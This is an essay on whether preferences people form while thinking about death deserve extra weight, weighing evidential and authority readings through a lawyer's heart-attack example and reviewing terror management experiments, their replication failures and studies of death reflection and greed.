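# Should preferences formed under mortality salience count more when specifying what people want?

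## What it means for preferences formed near death to count more

Mortality salience is the state of having one's own death in mind. People in that state, like people who fall gravely ill or lose someone close, often report that different things now matter to them. Anyone who has to act on what such a person wants, such as a doctor, a relative or an AI system, may then find that the preferences she expressed in ordinary life conflict with those she expressed close to death.

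Suppose a forty-year-old lawyer accepts a partnership that will keep her at the office most evenings. She turns down, without much regret, a job with shorter hours and more time with her husband and two children. Some months later she has a heart attack, and within a week she tells her husband from her hospital bed that she is going to resign, because the family comes first and always should have. A year later she is still a partner. She has given up one large client and is home for dinner more often than not, but she worked through half of the summer holiday. She meant what she said each time, so her sincerity doesn't settle which choice reflects what she wants.

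A preference here is a ranking of options that shows in what a person chooses or says she would choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) stresses that preferences are comparative, and Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, use the same point to separate preference from desire, which has a single object. The lawyer desired both a career and a family life throughout, and only their ranking changed.

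There is some dispute about what a preference is. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023), a survey of the subject within decision theory, treats preferences as mental states that cause choices, while many economists use the word as shorthand for the choices themselves. The difference matters for the lawyer because she chose nothing in hospital. She could not have gone to the office even if she had wanted to. If only choices count, her words that week are no evidence of a preference, and neither is much of what gravely ill people tell their families.

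A value is more general than a preference. It is a fairly lasting standard of what matters, and many preferences follow from it. For example, devotion to family is a value, and wanting to leave work at six on Tuesdays is a preference. The distinction is useful because a preference can change while every value behind it stays the same.

A momentary preference is what a person wants at the time of asking, whatever mood or cue is acting on her, and a reflective preference is what she still wants after informed, unhurried thought. It is tempting to file the hospital answer under the first heading and the answer at forty under the second. But she may have accepted the partnership in a glow of flattery, and a convalescent has more time to think than a busy lawyer does. The labels depend on how she reached each answer, and the date does not settle that. (Philosophers also speak of idealised preferences,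 the ones a person would have under stated better conditions such as full information.)

### What "near death" covers

The experiences grouped under mortality salience have little in common except their subject. At the mild end, a volunteer in a laboratory writes about her own death for about five minutes and then fills in a questionnaire. She learns nothing new and remains in good health. Psychologists devised the task to test terror management theory, the idea that people hold off the fear of death by clinging to their culture's beliefs. Sustained thought about death is longer and more detailed. Someone might imagine a specific death of her own and look back over her life from that point, but the death is still imaginary.

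A seriously ill person learns facts about her body and the time she has left, but she also faces pain, drugs, dependence on others and weeks away from work. A bereaved person may not be thinking about her own death at all, and she has lost someone whom many of her preferences were about. Dying differs from all of these because the person can't look back on it later. The lawyer could revise her hospital answer after a year, but we can't find out whether a dying patient's last answer would have lasted.

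A result from one of these settings applies to another only if its cause is present in both. Fear of death might be present in both, but a writing task doesn't include a cardiologist's forecast.

### Two readings of "count more"

Suppose the lawyer's husband thinks her answer in the hospital should count for more than the one she gave at forty. He could mean that family came first for her all along, but habit, her colleagues' ambitions and the feeling that there would always be time later hid this until the heart attack. On this evidential reading, her hospital answer is better evidence of what she already valued at forty. He could also mean, on what we can call the authority reading, that she is entitled to overrule her earlier self even if work really did come first for her then and her values have changed since.

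Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig's *Preference Discovery* gives an everyday example that fits the evidential reading. A woman who has always believed that celeriac tastes bad tries it and likes it. On the paper's account, she has corrected a mistake about a taste she already had, rather than acquired a new one, and the mistake had kept her from meals she would have enjoyed. The example works as a model only if there was a taste to discover, and the paper notes that psychological models often do without stable underlying preferences. If the lawyer at forty had no settled ranking of work and family, only a habit of saying yes to work, then the hospital answer cannot be evidence of such a ranking.

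An argument from medical ethics shows a different weakness in the authority reading. An advance directive records which treatment a person would want if she could no longer decide. Vogelstein's *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* defends the view that respect for a person's autonomy requires honouring only the desires she has now. By that argument, the lawyer in hospital may set aside the preferences she had at forty, but a year later she may also set aside the ones she had in hospital. On this view, her preferences have authority because she holds them now, and nearness to death adds nothing to it. Some further reason is needed for her hospital answer to bind her afterwards.

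When patients can no longer decide for themselves, medicine usually favours the earlier self. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes an orthodox ranking that puts a substantive directive first. Carter (2022), in *Advance Directives*, argues that decision-makers should work out what the patient would authentically prefer, drawing on more than the decisions she has made. This turns much of the question about which preferences have authority back into one about the evidence for what she would prefer.

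"Count more" might also mean having a larger weight in a formula that combines her answers. Someone would still have to justify that weight, and the two readings give different reasons for it.

### Four sources of a shift

Whether either reading applies depends on why her answer changed. She may have learned something, her situation may have changed while her values stayed the same, she may have been in a passing emotional state, or her values may have changed. These can occur together, and probably do after a heart attack.

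Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate the effect of information with two lottery tickets. A person is indifferent between them until she learns that the left one is the winner, and then she prefers it. Her derived preference changed, but her fundamental preference (one that does not rest on any further preference) stayed the same, because she wanted a winning ticket from the start. Similarly, the lawyer may always have wanted to see a good deal of her children and assumed that she could do so once the partnership had paid off, until a cardiologist told her to plan on fewer healthy years. If so, her hospital answer deserves more weight than the old one because it is better informed. But it is better informed because of the forecast, which she could have had from a routine check-up without the fright. If she misheard the forecast, and believes she has two years when the doctor said twenty, her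 new preference rests on that error.

Perhaps she learned little, and ranks family first because her options have changed. Working long evenings would now harm her health as well as her sleep. Her husband has taken leave and the children visit every afternoon. Even with the values she had at forty, she would put family first in these circumstances. In that case both answers are right for the time she gave them, and neither corrects the other. Her drift back towards work over the year is what we would expect as her strength returned.

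However, circumstances can change people's values. Schwartz (2006) reports in *Basic Human Values* that people typically come to care more about values they can easily pursue and less about values whose pursuit is blocked. Security and material well-being are exceptions, and become more important when threatened. So a long illness could make the lawyer care less about achievement because it is out of reach. Philosophers call a preference that has adjusted to what is available an adaptive preference. This possibility makes it harder to interpret the lawyer's new priorities as a discovery.

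She may also have been frightened, or euphoric at having survived. *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change* (Bardi, Lee and colleagues, 2009) cites comparisons in which people rated security values higher after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the ratings later returned to their earlier level. If her hospital answer was a similar fluctuation, it is weak evidence about what she wants for the rest of her life, and she should not send her resignation letter that week. But emotion alone is not enough reason to discount an answer. Franklin and colleagues note that people may feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, so a rule of trusting only calm reflection already assumes which preferences are the true ones. Her halfway position a year later doesn't settle the question either, because it could reflect a fright that wore off or an insight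 partly buried by her old routine.

Strohmaier and Messerli's example of a real change of values is an outgoing person who loses her taste for company after learning from a letter that someone she loved has died. Her new preference does not follow from this news together with something she already wanted, as the preference for the winning ticket did. Learning something can therefore change a person's values, so showing that the lawyer learned something does not rule out a change in hers. A better test, though only a thought experiment, is to imagine telling the lawyer at forty everything the cardiologist told her later. Information explains the shift if she would then have turned down the partnership, but not if she would have accepted it anyway.

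*A model of non-informational preference change* gives one account of what that something might be. It treats each option as a point in a space with many dimensions, only some of which motivate the person. When different dimensions begin to motivate her, her ranking of the options can change even though her beliefs about them have not. The lawyer always knew that a partner misses bedtimes, but this didn't motivate her at forty and now it does.

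Some economists have denied that such changes happen. As Strohmaier and Messerli recount, George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that fundamental preferences are stable and the same for everyone, and explained apparent changes by adding an underlying good that people want throughout. On this view, fashions come and go because people want social distinction and different clothes provide it. Likewise, one could say that the lawyer always wanted a life well spent and has changed her mind about what provides it. Strohmaier and Messerli answer that the assumptions needed to keep tastes fixed can be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace, and that some causes, such as heroin, plainly act on the brain, where preferences are stored. Their reply seems right. If Stigler and Becker were correct, the authority reading would never apply, because the lawyer's fundamental preferences would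 stay the same from year to year and every disagreement between her answers would be about facts. If her values can really change, then her remark that family "should have come first all along" may be false about what she used to value, and only the authority reading would still support it.

### How researchers measure values

Psychologists use questionnaires to find out whether people's values changed, and not just a few stated preferences. Schwartz distinguishes ten values and arranges them in a circle, so that neighbouring values share a motive and opposite ones conflict. Evidence from samples in 67 nations supports this arrangement. Schwartz adds in *Understanding values*, a shorter summary, that some values help people cope with anxiety while others express motives free of it. This distinction is useful to know before running studies that make people think about death.

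| Value | Goal | Place on the circle | Relation to anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change | Growth |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Openness to change | Growth |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness and self-enhancement | Growth |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Self-enhancement | Both |
| Power | Status, control over people and resources | Self-enhancement | Self-protection |
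| Security | Safety and stability | Conservation | Self-protection |
| Conformity | Restraint of what might upset others | Conservation | Self-protection |
| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs | Conservation | Self-protection |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people close to one | Self-transcendence | Growth |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence | Growth |

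The lawyer's move from work to family would show up as a fall in achievement and a rise in benevolence, which lie on opposing sides of the circle. Across four studies that measured the same people twice, Bardi and colleagues found that values mostly do shift in this linked way. In groups with no particular upheaval, people's earlier and later scores correlated at about .90 over a month and .60 over two years. In their study of 135 Australian adults, those who had more life-changing events over two years showed more change in their values, but the correlation was modest (.25), and the changes did not follow a common direction. The event score covered everything from the death of a spouse to a change of schools, so this is weak evidence about death in particular, but it does count against assuming that upheaval in general turns people towards their families.

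Bardi and colleagues cite a definition of value change that includes any change in questionnaire scores, even one that later reverses. A study may therefore report that the lawyer's values changed when her friends would say she had had a scare.

The other common instrument is the Aspiration Index, which separates intrinsic goals (self-acceptance, close relationships, community) from extrinsic ones (money, fame, appearance). Kasser (2019), in *An Overview of the Aspiration Index*, recommends adding up a person's ratings of the three extrinsic goals and subtracting the ratings of the three intrinsic ones, because a raw score shows little on its own. Someone who rates wealth 5 and community 6 has different priorities from someone who rates wealth 5 and community 2. Researchers also give people the index after a brief thought meant to make them feel insecure, to see whether their priorities shift.

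However, a difference score that tilts towards intrinsic goals can mean that someone cares more about her family or only that she cares less about money. Bradshaw, Conigrave and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Side of the American Dream*, point out that people who rate intrinsic goals highly often rate extrinsic goals highly too, so the two are not opposite ends of one scale. Across 105 studies with 70,110 participants, they found that intrinsic goals were associated with higher well-being (a correlation of .24), and that extrinsic goals were associated with lower well-being when they predominated over a person's other goals (−.22). These correlations with well-being do not show that someone whose priorities tilt this way after a heart attack has found out what she wanted.

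The change in the lawyer's score would depend largely on why she worked. If she worked for income and status, the index would show a clear shift from extrinsic to intrinsic goals after her week in hospital. If she loved the law and felt most competent and free when practising it, she would have moved from one intrinsic goal to another, and her difference score might hardly change.

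## Brief reminders of death in the laboratory

Most experiments on mortality salience use the short writing task. Researchers randomly assign people to write about either death or another topic, then compare what the two groups say or do. Because the assignment is random, the groups should not differ systematically in any other way. After the lawyer's heart attack, it was hard to tell whether the thought of dying or something else had changed her answer, but the writing task makes people think about death without the other effects of a heart attack.

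### From fear of death to worldview defence

The experiments grew out of terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon proposed in 1986. They took its central idea from the cultural anthropologist Ernest Becker, who argued that knowing they will die would paralyse people with anxiety if their culture did not assure them of their worth and safety.

Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?*, describe two parts to this protection, a worldview that gives life meaning and sets standards for how to live, and self-esteem, meaning the belief that one is living up to those standards. Sharing a worldview offers what *Death anxiety in the time of COVID-19* calls "symbolic immortality", a sense of permanence in the face of death. A partner in an old law firm might get some of it from seeing her name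 on the letterhead. Because worldviews differ and nobody can prove that theirs is correct, people depend on others to share their worldview. Someone who rejects it weakens the protection.

A reminder of death should therefore make people need their worldview and self-esteem more. They should warm to anyone who supports their worldview and be harsher towards anyone who rejects it. Psychologists call this worldview defence.

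If the theory is correct, a woman who thinks worse of her country's critics after writing about death is calming a fear and has learned nothing about the critics or the country. That would be a reason to give her new opinion less weight than her old one, unless the standards people cling to when frightened are also the ones they hold most deeply.

### The standard experiment

Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, gave participants the usual writing task. The death group described "the emotions that the thought of your own death arouses in you". They then wrote, as specifically as they could, what they thought would happen to them "as you physically die and once you are physically dead". The control group answered matching questions about dental pain. Because dental pain is also unpleasant, a bad mood is a less likely explanation for any later difference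 between the groups. Other experimenters have the control group write about something neutral, such as watching television.

After reminding participants of death, terror management researchers usually delay the question they care about, for example by having participants fill in a mood questionnaire or read a dull article. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023) explain in *Not so terrifying after all?* that, according to the theory, people first suppress thoughts of death and start defending their worldview only when they can no longer keep this up, after two to six minutes. Researchers call the early suppression a proximal defence and the later change in attitudes a distal defence.

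A classic way to measure worldview defence is to show Americans an essay criticising the United States, supposedly by an immigrant, and ask how much they like the author. Another is to ask what bail they would set for a woman arrested for prostitution. Rosenblatt and colleagues ran the first experimental test of the theory in 1989, with only 32 participants according to Rife and colleagues. According to Schindler and colleagues, people who had thought about death punished a prostitute more severely and gave more support to someone who had acted in line with cultural values. Psychologists have since run more than 1,000 studies of the same hypothesis.

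### What happened to people's goals

Kasser and Sheldon's *Of Wealth and Death* (2000) is more relevant to a choice between work and family than the studies of opinions about prostitutes and immigrants. Participants wrote short essays about either death or a neutral topic, then estimated their finances 15 years ahead. Those who had written about death expected to be worth more and to spend more on pleasures such as clothes and entertainment. In a second experiment, participants managed a forest in a game, and those who had written about death were greedier and used up more of it. The financial estimates measured what people expected rather than what they wanted, but the forest game did involve choices. The shift is the opposite of the lawyer's in hospital. The results fit the idea Kasser and Sheldon had set out to test, that insecurity makes people materialistic.

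Kosloff and Greenberg complicated this in 2009, in experiments that *Perceived Mortality and Perceived Morality* summarises. People played down the importance of extrinsic goals such as wealth and fame right after a reminder of death, but exaggerated it after a delay. Terror management theorists can explain both results by saying that people who are consciously thinking about death say what convention expects of someone facing it, and that once death is out of mind, they value wealth and status because their culture treats them as signs of worth.

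*Death, life, scarcity, and value* (2009) offers a rival explanation of the immediate answers. Things seem more valuable when they are scarce, and a reminder of death is a reminder that life is scarce. In one of its three studies, people valued life more highly after such a reminder. If this explanation is right, belittling fame could be a sound inference from a fact that people usually ignore, which would fit the evidential reading. But the answer reversed within minutes. The reversal doesn't make the later answer the considered one, because a filler task keeps people from thinking the matter over. Both answers look like momentary preferences, and an interviewer could get either by choosing when to ask.

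Kelley and Schmeichel (2015), in *Thinking about Death Reduces Delay Discounting*, found that thinking about death made people more willing to wait for money, though one might expect a reminder that life is short to do the opposite. Among their 118 participants, those who had thought about death would trade $50 now for $66.67 in three months, while those who had thought about dental pain wanted $72.84. But *Thinking about neither death nor poverty affects delay discounting* reports a preregistered replication, with the plan made public beforehand, in which thinking about death made no difference to people's choices.

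### The norm in view

Researchers have reported that reminders of death make people more helpful, tolerant and forgiving, but also more aggressive, punitive and materialistic. Critics complained that terror management theory could accommodate any result. Jonas and colleagues answered in 2008 that people reminded of death cling to whichever of their culture's norms is most prominent in their minds at the time.

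In one experiment, participants became more pacifist after a reminder of death, but only if they had just done a word-search puzzle about pacifism. In another, the reminder raised the bail people suggested for a prostitute only after prompts about security and conservatism, not after prompts about benevolence and universalism. Most people hold all of these values to some degree, and the prompt seems to have determined which of them the reminder strengthened.

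Schindler and colleagues pooled 61 experiments of this kind, with 8,195 participants. They measured effects with g, the difference between group averages in units of the standard deviation. Across 64 estimates, the extra influence of a reminder when a norm was in view was g = 0.34, a small to medium effect. In separate comparisons, the reminder moved people towards the norm when it was in view (0.40) and slightly away from it when it was not (−0.19). Prompting the norm without a reminder of death had almost no effect (−0.08). Taken at face value, these results suggest that a reminder of death makes people suggestible about which values to apply but doesn't consistently push them towards particular values.

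Research on shoppers gives similar results. *Terror Management Theory in the Consumer Domain* (Arendsen, Brugman and colleagues, 2025) sorted responses into three categories: wanting more money and products, preferring domestic and familiar goods, and giving or sharing. The average effects were all small (between 0.13 and 0.30) and broadly similar in size. So on average, people who think about death want a little more for themselves and also give a little more away. Because reminders of death increase both, they don't show in general what matters more to a person near death.

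### Small samples and missing results

It is now in doubt whether any of this happens at all, although the early summaries were encouraging. In 2010 Burke and colleagues pooled 277 experiments and found an average effect of d = 0.75, where d is nearly the same measure as g. With an effect that size, a random person from the group that thought about death would respond more defensively than a random person from the other group about 70% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

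But an average of published results can be much too high. Journals prefer findings that are statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5 per cent of the time. Researchers often don't submit experiments that find no significant difference. They can also analyse the same data in several ways and report only the analysis that gives a significant result, sometimes without seeing anything wrong with this.

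Small samples make this worse because they have low statistical power, which means an experiment will usually miss an effect even when it is real. *Managing the terror of publication bias* (Chen, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) advises future researchers to assume a correlation of r = .18 between the reminder and the response, which corresponds to a d of about 0.37. The average group in past experiments had around 28 people, according to the review's figure as quoted in *R.I.P Terror Management*, a critical post about it on the blog Replication Index. With two groups of 28 and a true effect of 0.37, an experimenter would get a significant result only about one time in four, because the observed d would have to reach about 0.54. The experiments that succeeded would therefore all overstate the effect by nearly half or more, and a reader who saw only those experiments could not tell.

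Statisticians try to correct for unpublished studies using the published ones. Small studies need large effects to reach significance, so one approach plots effects against sample sizes and extends the line to an imaginary study of unlimited size. Other methods use the distribution of significant results. If an effect is real, very strong results should outnumber those that barely reach significance.

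A reanalysis of Burke's data along these lines reduced the 0.75 to 0.61 or 0.32, depending on the assumptions. Four corrections to Schindler and colleagues' own estimate of 0.34 gave −0.36, −0.03, 0.05 and 0.15, and only the 0.15 differed reliably from zero. They don't interpret the −0.36 as a real reversal, because the method that produced it tends to underestimate effects when researchers have pushed their results to statistical significance. One of their models implied that a non-significant result was about a twentieth as likely to be published as a significant one.

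Some of the evidence was more favorable. More than half of the significant results were only just significant, which is a warning sign, but a stricter test of the stronger ones did find evidence of a real effect. Two of the correction methods also left small positive effects, of 0.16 and 0.18, when applied only to the published experiments. But most of the unpublished experiments had found nothing, so leaving them out removes the results that the corrections are meant to recover. Schindler and a colleague had run many of them. His team's results averaged 0.11, against 0.55 for Pyszczynski's, and it's hard to say why.

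### Attempts to repeat the effect

A large new experiment with its analysis fixed in advance avoids having to guess what is missing. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) reports one that 21 American laboratories ran with more than 2,200 participants. The organisers chose to replicate Greenberg and colleagues' 1994 essay experiment because they expected it to work. To test whether expert advice improves replications, they had about half of the laboratories follow a procedure based on the original article and revised after long exchanges with several of the original researchers. The other laboratories designed their own versions without help. Neither group found the effect. The paper concludes that the original result either was a false positive or depends on conditions that nobody yet understands or that no longer exist.

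Other attempts mostly agree:

- Sætrevik and Sjåstad (2022), in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, tested 101 people in a Norwegian laboratory and 784 Americans online. A reminder of death did not make either group more patriotic. It had no effect on their willingness to help others either.
- Treger and colleagues ran five studies that they had meant to build on the basic effect, and never found it. In one of them the death group liked the anti-American author significantly more than the control group did (4.14 against 3.60 on a seven-point scale). Pooling all the studies gave an effect close to zero.
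- Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia and colleagues (2019), in *Are we truly special and unique?*, repeated an experiment in which thinking about death had made people prefer an essay on how humans differ from animals. The original had 10 people in each group. The repetition had 64 in each and found no effect.

Some of these failures are more informative than others. Treger and colleagues did not preregister their studies, and each sample was large enough to detect an effect of the size Burke reported but not one as small as Schindler's. Their pooled result only partly addresses this.

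Defenders of the theory have objected mainly to how researchers ran the replications. One of the original authors told the Many Labs organisers beforehand that he or she would not run the study then, because data collection, from September 2016 to May 2017, fell around Donald Trump's election. Pyszczynski and two colleagues later complained that the organisers had departed from their preregistered plan, which they argued could hide a real effect. Chen and colleagues observe that the estimates were somewhat higher at the sites that took expert advice. However, *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* reanalysed the data under many combinations of analytic choices and found evidence against the effect in most of them. The estimates ranged from d = 0.03 to 0.18, so the dispute over the plan seems to matter less than it first appears.

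Another worry is that online participants may rush through the writing or treat it as a reasoning exercise. Schindler and colleagues found effects about half as large online as in the laboratory (0.21 against 0.40). But the laboratory experiments were smaller, and among them, too, the smallest reported the largest effects, as selective publication would produce. Most participants in Treger and colleagues' fifth study came to the laboratory, and that study also found no worldview defence.

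Culture may play a part. *No significant effect of mortality salience on unconscious ethnic bias*, a Japanese experiment, cites earlier work in which East Asian participants showed no reliable worldview defence, and suggests that people who value harmony more may be reluctant to give a critic low ratings. This explanation is plausible, and perhaps the ones about the election and the online samples are too. But each also narrows what the effect could explain. If a reminder of death works only on certain people under a particular protocol in a calm political year, it is unlikely to be what changed a frightened lawyer's mind in hospital.

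### Two readings of the same studies

Chen and colleagues included between 643 and 825 studies, depending on the analysis, and applied most of the available corrections. Some corrections gave a significant overall effect, but the one that extrapolates to a hypothetical, enormous study gave an effect at or slightly below zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that some of the studies reflect real effects, that these effects vary considerably, and that many individual findings may be spurious. They also advise anyone repeating the experiments to follow expert guidance on the procedure strictly.

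The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, who writes Replication Index, draws a harsher conclusion from the same data. He estimated that only 11 per cent of all the tests researchers ran, including unpublished ones, reached significance. That would be 11 significant results in 100 tests. In the worst case, every test of a real effect reached significance, and about 94 of the 100 tests had no real effect to find. Chance would make 5 per cent of those 94 tests significant, which is a little under 5 false positives, or 43 per cent of the 11 significant results.

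The estimate of 11 per cent has a range of 5 to 21 per cent. At most a fifth of the significant findings could be false if the true figure is 21 per cent, but all of them could be if it is 5 per cent. Replication Index's *Is Terror Management Theory Immortal?* (2022) had earlier estimated 14 per cent, using test results that software extracted from articles.

Schimmack's estimate is a worst case, and he accepts that he cannot show that most of the findings are false. He also finds that the data fit a model in which every study had the same very low power, which would mean that the effect is real everywhere but tiny. He sets aside 15 results that are too strong to come from chance or selective reporting, though he points out that mistakes or fraud could produce them. In a later post on Replication Index, he compares correcting a biased literature to making gold from base metals. The comparison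 seems to apply to his own estimates too, because they also depend on a model of which results are missing.

The two sides disagree about whether some of the effects are substantial, and neither gives a way to tell which ones are. Anyone citing Kasser and Sheldon's result about greed, or Kosloff and Greenberg's about extrinsic goals, as a fact about how people respond to death would need a large preregistered replication of that experiment.

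### Whether thoughts of death return after a delay

Rife and colleagues tested an earlier step in the theory. The writing task has to produce thoughts of death before people can defend themselves against them. Terror management researchers had claimed that people suppress these thoughts at first and that the thoughts rebound after a few minutes. In 22 laboratories across 11 countries, students wrote about death or dental pain. Some then went straight to a word task, while others first read an article about a renovated hotel.

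In one version of the word task, participants filled in 25 incomplete words, six of which could become words about death. For example, COFF followed by two blanks can become "coffin" or "coffee". Students who had written about death produced an average of 0.17 more death words. Among them, those who had read the hotel article produced 0.20 fewer than those who had not. In a second task, students made words from a set of letters, and the differences were smaller but in the same directions. So the writing task does bring death to mind, but these thoughts weakened after the delay.

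(The paper is inconsistent about its sample. The abstract gives 3,447 participants, the results section gives 3,415 out of 4,641 recruited, and the counts for the separate laboratories add up to 3,414. Differences this small could not affect the conclusions.)

This is awkward for the theory, because researchers had introduced the rebound to explain why worldview defence often appeared only after a delay. *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption*, a commentary on the replication, argues that ignoring the contradiction would be a step towards degenerative science. The replication also removes the usual explanation for Kosloff and Greenberg's finding that extrinsic goals rise later on. A defender could answer that a faint thought of death outside awareness has more effect than a vivid one within it, so worldview defence can grow while thoughts of death fade. Rife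 and colleagues measured only the thoughts, so they can't rule this out. But in the experiments Schindler and colleagues pooled, the effect was about the same with no delay task (0.39) as with one (0.31) or two (0.34).

Rife and colleagues also ask whether an effect of a fifth of a word is enough to shift anyone's attitudes. They suggest that the task may produce ordinary priming, in which writing about any subject makes related words come to mind more easily. In that case, the effect would not be specific to death. They collected most of their data in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when death was already on many people's minds, and they think this may have made their effects larger than usual.

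### How much weight a reminded answer deserves

If r = .18 is correct, a randomly chosen person who had written about death would give a more defensive answer than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the task had no effect. Knowing that a woman had recently thought about her death would then tell us very little about why she answered as she did.

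Writing about death changes neither a participant's information nor her circumstances, so if her answer changes, the cause must be a passing state of mind or a change in her values. Experimenters typically take their measurements within minutes, which is too soon to show that her values have changed. At most, then, the experiments show momentary preferences. Longer reflection on death and serious illness may work differently, and each needs its own evidence.

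On the evidential reading, the reminder would have to uncover a preference the person already had. The norm experiments count against this, because the same person could presumably become more forgiving after one prompt and more punitive after another, and both answers cannot be her settled ranking. Schindler and colleagues found larger effects for personal norms such as tolerance and compassion (0.47) than for rules about what one ought to do (0.25), which might suggest that a reminder makes people live up to standards they have already made their own. But the difference was no longer significant once they left out the unpublished studies, and in the personal-norm experiments too the researchers had chosen which standard to bring up. If the effect is real, a solicitor who mentions duty to family while discussing a will and a fundraiser who mentions generosity could draw out different wishes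 from the same client.

These experiments don't support the authority reading either. Five minutes of writing about death does not obviously give a person's new preferences authority over the ones she had that morning.

Believers in terror management theory and sceptics can therefore agree, for different reasons, that answers given after a brief reminder of death deserve no extra weight. If worldview defence is real, people's answers shift because they are managing fear, and if it isn't, there is no reliable shift to weigh. But the weakness of the evidence is also a reason not to dismiss such answers. A healthy woman has to think about her death when she writes her will, but the replications give very little support to a disappointed relative who says that fear of death distorted her judgement.

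## Sustained thought about one's own death and a shortened future

People who have nearly died often say that money and status stopped mattering to them. In early laboratory experiments, however, people who had just written about death wanted more wealth. Cozzolino, Staples and colleagues suggested in *Greed, Death, and Values* (2004) that the two groups had thought about death in different ways.

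The usual writing task is about death in general, with no particular death to imagine and no questions about the participant's life. Survivors of near-death experiences remember a specific accident or illness, and many describe reviewing their lives and feeling how they had affected other people. Cozzolino and colleagues built these features into a laboratory exercise called death reflection, which they expected to make greedy people less greedy.

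Blackie, Cozzolino and Sedikides (2016), in *Specific and Individuated Death Reflection Fosters Identity Integration*, explain the prediction with a dual-existential systems model. In this model, people who think of death in the abstract try to escape the thought and respond with worldview defence, while people who imagine their own death in detail engage with it and take stock of what matters to them. *Mortality salience and helping behavior amidst public crisis* draws a similar distinction between "hot" death anxiety and "cool" death reflection, though the word "cool" fits poorly, since the reflection exercise left some of Cozzolino's students fighting back tears.

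If the model is right, answers given after death reflection are closer to reflective preferences than answers given after the brief task, because people have thought about their lives first. But they have learned nothing new about how long they will live.

### The burning building and the raffle tickets

Students at California State University, Sacramento, filled in the Aspiration Index, then read a story and imagined it happening to them. In the story, they are asleep in a friend's apartment on the 20th floor of an old building when screams and smoke wake them. The doorknob burns their hand, flames burst in when they open the door, and the only window is painted shut. The story ends as they close their eyes and wait to die.

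The students then answered four questions about what they had thought and felt, how they would handle the final moments, their lives up to that point, and how their family would react. A control group imagined waking in the same apartment to a clock radio and the smell of coffee, then spending the day sightseeing and shopping with a relative. They also answered questions about their lives so far and the relative's feelings.

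Each student then came to an envelope of raffle tickets for a $100 gift certificate, with a flyer printed to look unrelated to the study. According to the flyer, earlier students had already taken tickets from the envelope, and later ones would get whatever this student left. In fact, every envelope held 20 tickets. The student could take as many as she liked, but each ticket she took improved her chances of winning and worsened everyone else's.

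In the control group, students with more extrinsic values took more tickets. Among those who had imagined the fire, values made no difference. Cozzolino and colleagues estimated that highly extrinsic students (one standard deviation above the average) took about 2.6 fewer tickets after reflecting on death than similar students in the control group. They based this estimate on lines fitted to all 48 students, probably only about eight of whom were that extrinsic.

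A horrible story might put people off taking tickets without making them reflect on anything, so in a second study all 56 students read about the fire, but some then answered irrelevant questions, such as how to improve the typography. A third study, with 90 students, compared death reflection with a single open question about their own death, much like the standard task, and with a question about their favourite music. The table gives the estimated change in tickets for students one standard deviation above and below the average in extrinsic values.

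| Students | Comparison | Highly extrinsic | Least extrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | Death reflection against a pleasant day | −2.59 | +1.30 |
| 56 | Four questions against irrelevant ones, after the same fire | −2.99 | +1.86 |
| 90 | Death reflection against the standard kind of question | −3.54 | +1.69 |

The first and last falls were statistically significant and the middle one narrowly missed. None of the rises was significant.

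The last row is the main evidence that the two ways of thinking about death have different effects. It is weaker evidence that they push people in opposite directions from where they started, because each would then have to differ from writing about music, and neither clearly did. Extrinsic students took somewhat fewer tickets after death reflection than after the music question, but the difference between these two conditions in how values related to greed had a p-value of .10. The same comparison between the standard question and the music question had a p-value above .20.

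Cozzolino and colleagues also found that life review, regrets and thoughts of other people made up 45 per cent of what students wrote after death reflection and 19 per cent after the standard question. But the death reflection exercise had asked students about their lives and families, so the difference is mostly due to the questions.

Another worry is that the researchers excluded 47 of the 241 students across the three studies because they took no tickets and might have misunderstood the flyer. Some of them may have been the least greedy people in the sample. But including them gave the same results, so the problem is less serious than it looks.

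### Whether less greed means truer values

The rises in the table fit badly with the natural explanation of the falls, which is that people's intrinsic values surface once they see their lives clearly. Students who already cared most about friendship and community took one or two more tickets after death reflection in every study, and three rises of similar size are harder to attribute to chance than one. Cozzolino and colleagues suggest that people may let go of whatever outlook they had, so that extrinsic people become less extrinsic and intrinsic people less intrinsic. If so, the exercise would weaken the connection between a person's values and her behaviour. A devoted mother who did it might become slightly more interested in money, and few people would think this showed what she really wants.

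In a possibly related study, Blackie and colleagues asked 81 students and staff at the University of Essex to rate 57 values after one of three tasks: death reflection, the standard writing task, or questions about a visit to the dentist. The death reflection group rated openness to change (4.83) and conservation (4.79) almost equally. The standard task group rated conservation higher than openness (4.70 against 4.21). The dental group rated openness higher (4.40 against 3.93), but the difference was not significant.

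Blackie and colleagues call openness to change "self-serving" and conservation "other-serving", and take the equal ratings as a sign that people had integrated conflicting parts of themselves. These labels are doubtful, because Schwartz's circle puts the contrast between one's own success and other people's welfare on the other axis, which runs from self-enhancement to self-transcendence. It isn't selfish to want an adventurous life or generous to want to be safe. The group also had only 27 people, so failing to find a difference is poor evidence that the two sets of values mattered equally. Even if they did, valuing two things equally doesn't settle how to choose between them, as when a lawyer who values work and family equally has to decide what time to go home.

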